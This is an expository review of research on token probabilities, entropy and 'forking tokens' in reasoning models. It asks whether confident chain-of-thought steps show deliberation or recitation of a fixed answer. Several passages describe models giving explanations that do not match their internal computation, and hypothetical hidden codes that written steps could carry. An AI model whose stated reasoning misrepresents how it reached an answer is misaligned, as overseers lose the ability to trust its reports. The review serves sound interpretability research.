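Wang and colleagues averaged the entropy of each token that occurred more than 100 times to see which kinds the model was uncertain about. The tokens with the highest averages were mostly words that connect parts of an argument, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "because", or introduce an assumption, such as "suppose" and "given". Those with the lowest were word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas. The researchers call tokens with entropy above 0.672 "forking tokens" because different choices there may lead the text in different directions.

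*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) used model confidence to choose where to branch a solution, and this way of selecting tokens gave a different list. On AIME problems, the most common forking tokens were variables, digits and operators, such as "a", "5" and "=". On the 2024 problems, 83% of the forking points came right after or in the middle of a key reasoning step, for instance partway through an equation.

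Both lists can be right, because one ranks tokens by average entropy and the other by how often they appear at forks. If "5" occurs 10,000 times and is uncertain 3% of the time, it accounts for 300 uncertain positions. If "suppose" occurs 200 times and is uncertain 80% of the time, it accounts for only 160, even though its average entropy is higher. Charts can also leave tokens out. *Mitigating Overthinking* reports that its high-entropy tokens were mainly transition words, but its chart included only complete English words, so digits and symbols couldn't appear in it.

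The tokens a model is most uncertain about are not necessarily the ones that matter most to its answer. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which six open-weight models had to answer from only some of the sentences in a chain. Keeping the most uncertain (highest-entropy) sentences was no better than keeping random ones, and neither was keeping the most certain. For example, when at least half of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025 problems was removed, random selection preserved 78–90% of the original accuracy, compared with 60–89% for keeping the most uncertain sentences and 40–79% for keeping the most certain.

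When the researchers selected individual tokens instead of sentences, keeping those with low entropy did beat random selection, but only on maths. They traced this to numbers, which often have low entropy and carry much of the content of a calculation. In the pens log, for example, the answer "24" had a probability of 0.99.

### Changing the temperature only at forking tokens

Wang and colleagues tested the role of forking tokens by using two temperatures in the same response, one where entropy exceeded 0.672 and the other everywhere else. They varied one temperature at a time, kept the other at 1, and measured accuracy on the AIME problems.

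Lowering the temperature at forking tokens hurt accuracy much more than lowering it at other tokens. Raising it at forking tokens gave much better results than raising it at other tokens, where a higher temperature could make the model write nonsense. Wang and colleagues conclude that forking tokens benefit from a relatively high temperature, which fits their role as points where the reasoning can branch.

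Part of this contrast follows from how temperature works. For a choice between two tokens, the probability of the likelier one changes as follows:

| Temperature | Uncertain position | Near-certain position |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.9999 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

Doubling the temperature hardly changes the uncertain choice, but it raises the chance of the unlikely token at the near-certain position from 1% to 9%. If that happens at most positions, including those inside words and formulas, the text soon becomes incoherent. Lowering the temperature has almost no effect at near-certain positions because there is little uncertainty left to remove.

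Lowering the sampling temperature at forking tokens hurt performance, which suggests that some variety at those positions helped the model solve the problems. But the experiment changed the temperature at about a fifth of all tokens together, so it can't show which of them affected an answer.

### How "wait" can be a confident token

*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a reasoning model wrote "wait" with high confidence, even though the word is on the list of high-entropy words. The researchers studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. From 6,023 responses to test problems, they took the 100 that contained "wait" most often. At the 492 places they examined, the model had given "wait" an average probability of 0.88.

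The two findings use different measures, token probability and entropy, and both can be high at the same position. If "wait" has a probability of 0.88 and 20 other tokens share the remaining 0.12 equally, the entropy is about 0.73 nats. That is above the 0.672 threshold, so the position would count as a forking token even though the model strongly favoured "wait".

The choice of responses also matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over all the places where Qwen3-8B wrote a word, whereas Ding and colleagues chose the responses with the most "wait"s. In those, one "wait" may have made the next more likely. Ding and colleagues tested this by inserting a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that had none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of "wait" rose about 100-fold. It was probably tiny to begin with, so it may have stayed small, but the effect could build up in a response that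 already repeats the word.

Finally, the studies used different models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1 may well have learned to produce "wait" as a matter of style, and its probabilities needn't match those of Qwen3-8B.

Any log also records a word's probability mainly at the places where the model wrote it, which tend to be the places where the word was likely. Suppose a model could write "wait" at 100 places, and gives it a probability of 0.05 at 90 of them and 0.95 at the other 10. The average probability is 0.14 over all 100 places, but about 0.66 over the 14 or so where the model will write "wait".

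The 0.88 figure calls for some caution. Ding and colleagues report an average of 106 "thinking tokens" (words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but") per response, of which 37% were "wait". That implies about 39 uses of "wait" per response, but they report only 492 in the 100 most extreme responses, or about five each. The 492 may therefore be a subset that they selected in some further way.

Even so, the result shows that a model can assign high probability to a word that expresses hesitation. A display that colours tokens by probability would show such a "wait" in the same colour as "6 × 4 = 24".

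The probability of "wait" also doesn't show whether the hesitation was useful. When Ding and colleagues lowered the logits of eight such words and phrases during generation, accuracy on MATH500 stayed about the same and responses became roughly 1,000 tokens shorter. Ding and colleagues suggest that high-probability uses of "wait" help keep the model stuck in repeated checking.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (Zeng, Hua and colleagues, 2026) gives a contrary example. In one chain by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, "wait" appeared 17 times. Each token's score is the number of standard deviations its logprob was above or below the average for that response. Two early "wait"s scored 0.47 and 0.22 and introduced checks of how the model had read the question. Two later ones scored -3.87 and -4.13. At the last of these, the model reopened a result it had already confirmed,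 which led to about 700 more tokens of fruitless reasoning.

In this chain, the "wait"s that the model generated with high confidence were the useful ones. This is only one example, and the labels "productive" and "wasteful" are the researchers' judgements, but it shows that the same word can be expected at one point in a response and surprising at another.

### The thinking phase and the final answer

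Reasoning models usually write a long thinking phase and then a shorter answer for the user. Zeng and colleagues compared the two phases in five open-weight models on maths problems, measuring the share of tokens in each phase whose logprob was above the average for the response. The share was 3 to 20 percentage points higher in the answer. The gap was smallest in Qwen3-8B (78.4% in the thinking phase, 81.0% in the answer) and largest in the distilled DeepSeek model that Ding and colleagues also studied (71.6% and 91.5%).

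These percentages are the share of tokens whose logprob is above the response's average, not token probabilities. If a response has nine tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.10, the unlikely token lowers the average enough that the other nine are above it, so the share is 90%. The share would still be 90% if those nine tokens had probabilities of only 0.70. The result shows that the answer contains fewer tokens that are unlikely relative to the response's average, not that its tokens are 3% to 20% more probable.

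Zeng and colleagues interpret the thinking phase as a demanding search and the answer as a statement of a decision already made. However, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, point out that answer tokens mostly summarise or mimic conclusions from the thinking phase, so they can look confident even when the reasoning was poor. They recommend removing the answer before scoring a response. Otherwise, two equally uncertain chains could get different average scores because one has a longer answer.

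Kong and colleagues also found that the relationship between average confidence and correctness depended on difficulty. They measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. When gpt-oss-120b wrote programs for a coding benchmark, right answers had higher average confidence overall, but on problems it solved less than 20% of the time, wrong answers scored slightly higher, at 9.03 compared with 8.79.

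### How training lowers entropy

The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models often makes their token probabilities more extreme. Researchers call a severe version of this entropy collapse. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) tracks it in eleven open models from four families. Average entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 training steps, about a twelfth of the total, and by then the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. If $R$ is performance and $H$ is average entropy, the following equation fits the results well:

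$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ come from fitting the curve. On this account, a model improves by producing less varied output, and its performance can't rise above $b - a$, the value it reaches when entropy is zero.

Entropy falls because training makes the tokens in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* that tokens in the better attempts cause most of the fall. A token that is already likely appears in more of those attempts, so training tends to raise its probability more often, which lowers the probability of the alternatives.

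A common safeguard called clipping can add to the effect. Once a token's probability has changed by a set proportion, typically 20%, clipping stops the update from pushing it further. A token at 0.50 can then rise to 0.60, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. The probabilities of unlikely alternatives therefore grow slowly, even when those alternatives work. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28% while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy increased instead of collapsing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly reports that entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one.

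Models can also get better at reasoning without losing entropy. Jin and colleagues trained one model with an extra term that pushed entropy back up whenever it fell below its starting level. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed.

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct responses generally had higher average logprobs than its incorrect ones. Ordinary training raised both averages and narrowed the gap. For someone reading a log, a mean step score of 0.98 may therefore be a weaker sign of correctness after training than before, even if the model has become more accurate.

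A fall in average entropy doesn't by itself show what changed in the model. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) lists three possible causes: the model may have stopped making certain errors, dropped redundant wording, or lost valid ways of solving the problem.

The positions where a model is uncertain can stay largely the same during training. Wang and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-14B with reinforcement learning and had the final model answer each question from six maths benchmarks 16 times. They then scored these answers with versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy under the final model, 86.67% were also in the top 20% under the base model, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

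Entropy also tended to rise most where it had been highest, while near-certain positions hardly changed. This training run used the looser 28% limit, which helps preserve entropy, so the rise doesn't necessarily contradict the reports of collapse. The overlap might be smaller with a recipe that lets entropy collapse.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. Qwen3-32B averaged 70.7% on the six benchmarks, compared with 66.6% when they used every token. The gain was 3.0 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and only 0.5 for the 8-billion-parameter one. Training on the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. Uncertain positions thus seem to matter a great deal for what a model learns, but each one doesn't necessarily change the answer to a particular problem.

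### Resampling from a token

One way to find out whether a token mattered is to replace it and let the model continue. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, did this systematically with GPT-3.5:

1. They generated one response and recorded the likely alternatives at every position.
2. At each position, they tried every candidate token with a probability of at least 5%, and generated 30 continuations from each.
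3. A second model extracted the final answer from every continuation.
4. They compared the answers that followed from different tokens and from neighbouring positions.

If $p_t(w)$ is the probability of token $w$ at position $t$, and $P(a \mid w)$ is the chance of reaching answer $a$ after writing it, the overall chance of that answer just before the token is

$$P_t(a) = \sum_{w} p_t(w)\,P(a \mid w)$$

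A token is a real fork if $P(a \mid w)$ differs a lot between candidates. The log gives only $p_t(w)$.

In one example, the model had to identify an actress from her date of birth before it could answer a question about her. Until the 34th token, continuations most often ended in Robin Tunney, the correct answer. The model then wrote "Mia", and from there almost every continuation ended in Mia Sara, the wrong answer. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last, so a reader who looked only at the end of the log would miss the earlier uncertainty.

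In a physics problem, the model wrote an equation whose correct result was 8.9, but it began the result with "9" (54% probability) instead of "8" (29%) and got 9.8. In a word problem about electricity use, the answer varied with the token after "weekly consumption". An opening bracket most often led to $3,528, and "by" most often led to $504.

The table sets the physics example beside the harmless "At" from Wen and colleagues' football example and two tokens from the invented pens log.

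| Token written | Probability | Main alternative | Effect of the alternative on the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "At" (football) | 0.252 | "After" (0.222) | None |
| "Split" (pens) | 0.46 | "One" (0.41) | None |
| "9" (physics) | 0.54 | "8" (0.29) | Would begin the correct result |
| "6" after "18 / 3 =" (pens) | 0.99 | "5" (0.001) | Would probably change 24 to 20 |

The two least likely tokens in the table don't affect the answer, while the most likely one affects it greatly. However, the model would write "5" only about once in a thousand runs. A token's influence on the answer is separate from the chance that the model would have written something else, and a log shows only that chance. Bigelow and colleagues would not test "5", because its probability is below their 5% cutoff.

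Bigelow and colleagues analysed about 30 questions per task, using a statistical test to find sudden shifts in the model's likely answers. At least one shift occurred in 63% of responses on a task that required joining the last letters of four names, 43% on MMLU, 27% on GSM8K and none on simple coin-flip puzzles.

They also estimated the chance that the model would get through a whole response without picking an alternative that greatly shifted the likely answers. The averages ranged from 13% on MMLU to 33% on a set of algebra problems. Even the coin-flip puzzles averaged only 20%. The responses they examined had no abrupt change, but the model could easily have picked alternatives that would have led to different answers. These risks build up over a long text.

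Zhou and colleagues used resampling to check how well entropy identifies forks. For each problem in MATH500, they picked five positions with large jumps in entropy and five with very small or no jumps, then generated 16 new endings from each. The number of different final answers divided by 16 averaged 0.63 after the large jumps and 0.47 after the others, so entropy is a useful but imperfect guide to forks.

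The second figure is surprisingly high, since it means seven or eight different answers from positions where the model's uncertainty had barely increased. This is probably because resampling replaces everything after the chosen position, including any later forks. Varied answers therefore don't show that the token at that position was itself important. Isolating its effect requires comparing continuations from different tokens at the same position, as Bigelow and colleagues did.

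That comparison took about a million tokens for each response, or around $2 with GPT-3.5, and would take more with reasoning models, which write much longer chains. With 30 continuations per token, the estimated share of any one answer has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points, so small differences between two tokens may be due to chance. A developer can save money by resampling only at the positions with the largest jumps in entropy, but will then miss forks like the "6" in the pens log, where the model was almost certain.

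## Does a run of high-confidence steps show whether a model is deliberating?

A run of high-confidence steps is weak evidence about whether a model is deliberating. Such runs are common when the written steps determine the answer, but also when the model had the answer before it wrote the first step. A run would be strong evidence only if it were much more likely in one case than in the other, and the difference is probably small.

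### The argument in numbers

Let $D$ be the hypothesis that the steps of a run settle its answer, and let $R$ be the rival hypothesis that the model is reciting steps towards an answer it already has. Let $E$ be a log in which every step scores above 0.9. According to Bayes' theorem, seeing $E$ should change the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid R)}$$

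The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. A ratio well above 1 supports deliberation, one well below 1 supports recitation, and one near 1 supports neither.

Suppose that such a log occurs in 85% of deliberating runs and 95% of reciting runs. These numbers are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so someone who began with even odds should lower the probability of deliberation from 50% to 47%:

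$$\frac{0.85}{0.85 + 0.95} = 0.47$$

Someone who thought there was an 80% chance that the model was deliberating should lower that to 78% after reading the log, and someone who started at 20% should lower it to 18%. Two people who disagreed beforehand will disagree almost as much afterwards.

The exact rates matter less than whether both are high. If both are at least 85%, seeing a run of high-confidence steps can move even odds that the model is deliberating only to somewhere between 46% and 54%. High rates are plausible when steps are scored by their mean, since more than half of the tokens in hard maths reasoning can be near-certain. They are less plausible when steps are scored by their minimum, because most long chains contain at least one unlikely token. Measuring the real rates would require another way to tell which runs are deliberating.

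The 85% and 95% figures already describe the whole log, so a reader should apply the ratio of 0.89 only once. Applying it separately for each of the eight confident steps would wrongly lower the probability to 29%.

If the eight steps in a log are independent, and all eight score above 0.9 in about 85% of deliberating runs and 95% of reciting runs, a single step scores above 0.9 in 98.0% of deliberating runs and 99.4% of reciting runs. Starting from even odds, one confident step lowers the probability that the model is deliberating to 49.6%, and eight lower it to 47%.

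Real steps aren't independent, because the probabilities in each step take all the earlier text as given. Once a model has written "18 / 3 = 6", a confident "6 × 4 = 24" is likely under either hypothesis. If $c_k$ means that step $k$ scores above 0.9, the ratio for the whole log is

$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid R)} = \prod_{k=1}^{8} \frac{P(c_k \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}, D)}{P(c_k \mid c_1, \ldots, c_{k-1}, R)}$$

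Suppose the rates for the first step are the same as before, but if the first step is confident, each later step is confident 99.5% of the time in deliberating runs and 99.8% of the time in reciting runs. Seeing eight confident steps then lowers the probability that the model is deliberating only from 50% to 49.1%.

### Four cases

A model can recite a familiar solution with high confidence. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many worked solutions are online, so a model may have learned both the answer, 5 pence, and the usual algebra. It would then assign a high probability to each line of the algebra, even if it would have given the same answer without writing the algebra out.

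A calculation that the model needs can be just as predictable. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, use the example of a simple program that computes Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems. Each number depends on all the earlier ones:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i \, C_{n-1-i}, \qquad C_0 = 1$$

The sequence begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. The program reads the list so far, computes the next number and adds it to the list. The program is deterministic, so a log of its output would show a probability of 1.00 for every entry. Yet the final number depends on the earlier entries, since 42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. If someone changed the 5 to a 6 just before the last step, the program would return 44.

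A language model multiplying 47 by 36 might write that 47 × 30 is 1,410 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 1,692. Every number follows from the problem, so the model may assign each one a high probability, but it might get the total wrong if it couldn't write the parts down first.

A model can also write confident text after it has settled on an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for the sum of 36 and 59 in one word. It wrote "95". When they asked how it got that, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The model had already written the answer, so this explanation can't have determined it. The explanation's tokens probably still had high probabilities, because schools teach addition this way.

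In *Filtered Reasoning Score*, nine open-weight models wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and GPT-4o mini graded a sample of their reasoning. For Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, the most confident half of the solutions scored 81.5 out of 100 on average, but the most confident tenth scored 69.7. Many solutions in that top tenth were a short piece of working followed by repetition, which raised the token probabilities without adding anything to the solution.

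Finally, a model can show low confidence without deliberating. In the football example, the Llama model split its probability between "At", "After" and "Now" at the start of its closing sentence, but all three led to the same answer.

Free choices of wording also weaken the evidence from low scores. With the invented rates, at least one step scores 0.9 or below in 15% of deliberating runs and 5% of reciting runs, so seeing a low score would raise the probability of deliberation from 50% to 75%. If a free choice of wording also produces a low score in 40% of runs, whether or not the model is deliberating, then low scores appear in 49% of deliberating runs and 43% of reciting runs. Seeing one would then raise the probability from 50% to only 53%.

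### Why confidence doesn't show mere autocompletion

Uniformly high probabilities are weak evidence that the model is merely autocompleting, if "autocompleting" means writing text towards an answer that is already fixed. The invented log raises the probability of this recitation hypothesis only from 50% to 53%, which is too small a change to support a firm conclusion either way.

If "autocompleting" means predicting the next token, a language model does it for every token it generates, whether that token has a probability of 0.99 or 0.46. Readers therefore can't use the probability to tell whether the model is autocompleting or doing something else.

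We should also expect high probabilities when a step correctly uses the result of an earlier one. If a model uses the "6" from step 3 of the pens problem, "24" should be nearly certain after "6 × 4 =". A low probability there would suggest that the model was bad at multiplication or was not using its earlier steps.

### Computation inside a single forward pass

A log records only the probabilities that come out of each forward pass, not the computation that led to them.

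Lindsey and colleagues studied what happens inside a pass by building a more readable imitation of parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku. It contains 30 million units called features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept such as a word or a rhyme. They traced which features contributed to a given output, then checked the result by strengthening or suppressing those features in the original model.

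In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like", which led towards the planned ending.

When the researchers suppressed the features for both words and strengthened one for "green", the final word changed only if they did this at the line break. When they strengthened the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time.

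A log would not have shown this plan. At the line break, the model predicts the first word of the next line, so the log would list "His" and other possible opening words. The word "rabbit" would first appear at the end of the line, perhaps with a high probability, and a reader couldn't tell whether the model had chosen it at that point or six words earlier.

It isn't clear how common such planning is. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated, and their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Results from open-weight models are mixed:

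- *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that strengthening rhyme features changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. But these models did not plan backwards, which would mean choosing earlier words to lead up to the rhyme.
- In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read information about the rhyme at the line break, and this ability emerged in larger models. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.
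- *What's the plan?* (2026) identifies a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to words rhyming with "night" and also to the line break after the first line. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B did not stand out at the line break.

The Llama result doesn't rule out a plan. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) points out that its method selects features because they help write a rhyming word, so it can detect a plan only if the plan is visible through those features.

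Arithmetic is another example of hidden computation. When Haiku added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated that the sum was near 92, and another computed the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Combining the two gave 95. A log would show the probability of "95" but neither path. The model's explanation would add tokens about carrying the 1 to the log, although the network didn't compute the sum that way.

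A single forward pass can contain more than one step of reasoning. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku wrote "Austin". Features for Texas were active inside the network, although the model never wrote the word. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model wrote "Sacramento". They also found that the model was using a more direct route from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

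For an easy problem, then, a network may already have done the work internally that its written steps appear to do. These case studies show that this can happen in one model, but not how often it happens in long chains of thought.

### Reasoning tokens as state

Although much can happen inside a pass, Levy and colleagues argue that the written steps carry information from one pass to the next, since each pass starts from the text written so far. Inference software usually stores some of the network's intermediate results to save time, but the network could recompute all of them from the text. The tokens are therefore the "state" of the computation, the information it needs to continue.

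Levy and colleagues compare this to solving a problem on a whiteboard when your memory resets every ten seconds and you can add only one word between resets. The words on the board must contain whatever you will need later, but they don't have to describe how you worked it out.

The board may not show all the work. A variant of the Catalan program could compute two numbers at a time and write only the second, so that its output would be 1, 5, 42. The symbols also may not have their usual meaning. Another variant could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back, which would give 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. Both variants would give every entry as high a probability as the original program does, so a reader couldn't detect the missing numbers or the added 10 from token probabilities.

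Treating tokens as state also helps explain how an unwritten plan can last. The plan to end a line with "rabbit" wasn't in the text, but the model could work it out again from the first line on each new pass, or the software could reuse the stored results. The answer to a maths problem could persist in the same way while the model wrote out one high-confidence step after another.

*State over Tokens* is a conceptual argument rather than an experiment. The Catalan variants show that hidden codes are possible, but not that language models use them. Levy and colleagues suggest that training on ordinary language may encourage models to use words in roughly their usual sense. Their account makes it plausible that written steps determine the answer when a problem needs more computation than one pass can provide, but it can't show whether this happened in a particular run.

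### Log probabilities of AI scientist agents

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) measured both token probabilities and the quality of reasoning, but didn't compare them run by run. It tested AI agents, which are models that use software tools repeatedly to work through a task, in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. Some tasks, such as simulating a material, followed a well-defined procedure. Others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

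Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the hypotheses, tests and evidence in a sample of the runs. In 68% of them, the agent gathered evidence and then ignored it. The agent revised a belief after finding contrary evidence in only 26%.

The log probabilities came only from gpt-oss-120b. They averaged -0.20 in the procedural domains and about -0.27 in the less confident domains, which included identifying ions and unknown molecules. These averages correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 0.82 and 0.76. Agents ignored evidence in 82% of runs on procedural tasks and 60% of runs on hypothesis-driven tasks, so they ignored it more often on the tasks where confidence was higher.

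This doesn't show that confidence is associated with careless reasoning. The rates of ignored evidence combine all three models, and gpt-oss-120b ignored evidence much less often (35%) than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (81%) or GPT-4o (77%). The combined rates mostly reflect the other two models, whose token probabilities the researchers didn't have. The type of task could also explain both differences. Procedural tasks may involve more code and other predictable text, and an agent following a set procedure can often ignore a result without harm.

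Ríos-García and colleagues did relate the log probabilities to how easily an agent could benefit from help. They gave agents part of an earlier successful run and let them continue. In procedural domains, where confidence was higher, one or two successful steps were enough to improve the results. In domains where confidence was lower, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. Average confidence therefore seems to reflect the kind of task, but it doesn't show whether the steps in any one run determined the answer.

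### Forks, accuracy and matched prompts

Logs do show open alternatives at forks, such as the token in Bigelow and colleagues' physics problem where the model began a wrong result but could easily have begun the right one. But confirming that a token is such a fork requires resampling, and even then a random draw may have settled the answer rather than anything the model worked out.

Forks also don't help much with a run of high-confidence steps, because such a run has few of them. The Catalan program illustrates that the absence of forks doesn't show that the answer was fixed in advance. The objection therefore holds for particular uncertain tokens, once someone has tested them, but not for the confident steps.

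Confidence often goes with accuracy, but the relationship varies widely between models and question sets, which weakens the objection that confidence must reflect something about the reasoning. Chen and colleagues tested eight model variants on four sets of difficult maths and science questions. For each combination, they sorted the responses into five groups by average logprob and correlated the groups' confidence with their accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.53, but ranged from -0.86 to 0.98 and was negative in 5 of the 32 combinations. Qwen3-30B-Thinking had strongly negative correlations on two of the four sets. With only five groups, a correlation can be high even when confidence barely separates individual right and wrong responses.

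Token probabilities may also agree with a model's self-reported confidence. *Oops, Wait* compares this confidence with the difference in probability between words typical of correct reasoning and words typical of incorrect reasoning, and reports correlations between 0.86 and 0.99 in three reasoning models. This suggests that the two measures reflect something in common, but both could be high when a model has recognised a familiar problem.

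Confidence can predict accuracy without showing that a model is deliberating, because a model that recites a familiar solution will often be both confident and right. The link between confidence and the quality of the written reasoning also varies between models. In one experiment, Phi-4-Reasoning's most confident solutions had worse reasoning, while a small DeepSeek model's reasoning scores rose from 72.2 in the most confident half of its solutions to 79.9 in the most confident tenth. Those scores measure qualities such as consistency and relevance, not whether the written reasoning produced the answer.

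Comparing the same model on matched prompts is more promising. A developer could run the original pens problem many times, then run it many times with the answer, 24 pounds, included in the prompt. The model and the subject would be the same, so they couldn't explain a difference in confidence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every step scores above 0.98 in 30% of the ordinary runs and 60% of the runs with the answer supplied. Such a log would then be twice as likely when the model had been given the answer. If both explanations were equally likely beforehand, seeing the log would raise the probability that the model had been given the answer to 67%.

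However, a model that has worked out an answer internally may behave differently from one that can copy it from the prompt. The model may also settle on the answer early in some ordinary runs and late in others. The comparison can show how access to the answer affects a model's confidence, but not directly which ordinary runs involved deliberation.

*Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had three reasoning models rate videos on a five-point scale and measured what share of the probability on the five options went to the most likely one. This share was usually very close to 1 with thinking turned on, but at least one of the models spread its probability more evenly with thinking turned off.

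Turning thinking on clearly changed the final probabilities. The written reasoning may have settled a rating that was still open, or the model may have written down the rating it already favoured while thinking and then copied it into the answer. Matched prompts could become a useful test if a developer first had examples of runs where the steps settled the answer and runs where they didn't. Identifying those examples requires evidence from outside the log, such as forced answering or probes.

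## Which tests show whether the written steps settle the answer?

The most direct tests cut a chain of thought short or change some of its steps, then check whether the model still gives the same answer. Others predict the answer from the network's internal activity before the model writes it. No single test is conclusive, partly because a model may follow its written steps even when it could have answered without them.

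### Three ways to follow the answer through a chain

Boppana and colleagues compared three methods on chains from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. All had four options. At each step, the researchers tried to predict the model's eventual answer:

1. A probe, which is a small classifier, read the network's internal activations up to that point. The researchers had trained it on chains cut at random lengths, with the model's own final answer as the target.
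2. In forced answering, they cut the chain off, added the marker that ends the thinking phase and the opening of an answer field, and read the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token.
3. A reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only the question and the text so far. It had to infer which option the other model was heading towards, without solving the question, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

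If the first two methods can predict the answer long before the reader can, the model may have settled on it before the written steps show it. The first two methods did predict the answer much earlier on MMLU, but on GPQA-Diamond all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

To summarise the pattern, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain and took the difference between the rates:

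| Model and questions | Probe and reader | Forced answering and reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

These are differences in slope, so 0.417 doesn't mean the probe was right 41.7 percentage points more often than the reader. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 95% over a chain while the reader's rises from 35% to 95%. The slopes are 0.10 and 0.60, so the difference is 0.50. If the accuracies stayed at 90% and 30% throughout, the difference would be 0, even though the answer would be much harder to predict from the text than from the activations. A low value is good evidence of step-dependent reasoning only if the accuracies also start close together, as R1's roughly did on GPQA-Diamond.

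The reader was instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, which may explain some of its delay on MMLU. This can't easily explain the contrast between the two question sets, because the reader had the same instructions for both.

Two of R1's MMLU chains illustrate the patterns. On a question about the term "New World Order", the probe gave one option a probability of more than 90% before R1 began reasoning. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python 3, the probe at first predicted an answer that would have been right in Python 2. At step 38, R1 wrote about the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

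A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the network. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels. It was right 28% of the time, about chance, compared with 88% for the real probe. But a probe may also succeed by detecting the kind of question that usually has a certain answer, so an early correct prediction doesn't rule out that later steps could have changed the outcome.

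The researchers had Gemini mark places where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In R1's MMLU chains, these turning points were about half as frequent when the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout (0.020 per step) as in other chains (0.045). For gpt-oss-120b, the rates were 0.053 and 0.096. So backtracking occurs mostly in chains where the internal prediction is less settled. The paper's abstract uses the stronger phrase "almost exclusively", but R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that about 15% of its turning points came in the consistently confident chains.

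The timing of individual turning points was less consistent. For R1 on MMLU, a reconsideration was about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction, but this didn't hold on GPQA-Diamond. A written "wait" is some evidence that the answer is still unsettled in that chain, but it doesn't reliably mark when the answer changes.

If an answer is already fixed, stopping early should reduce accuracy only slightly. Boppana and colleagues stopped R1's chains once the probe reached a chosen confidence and used its prediction as the answer. They report that accuracy stayed about the same while the model wrote as much as 80% fewer tokens on MMLU and 30% fewer on GPQA-Diamond. Settings that kept 97% of the original accuracy cut tokens by 68% on MMLU and 50% on GPQA-Diamond.

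### The probability of an answer at a chosen moment

Forced answering reads token probabilities too, but those of the answer, at a moment the researcher chooses. In the pens log, "24" had a probability of 0.99 after "6 × 4 =", when the text left little else to write. Forced answering can measure how likely "24" would be as the answer after step 1, before any calculation. If $x$ is the question, $s_1, \ldots, s_k$ are the first $k$ steps and $c$ is the text that prompts for an answer, the probability of answer $a$ is

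$$q_k(a) = P(a \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_k, c)$$

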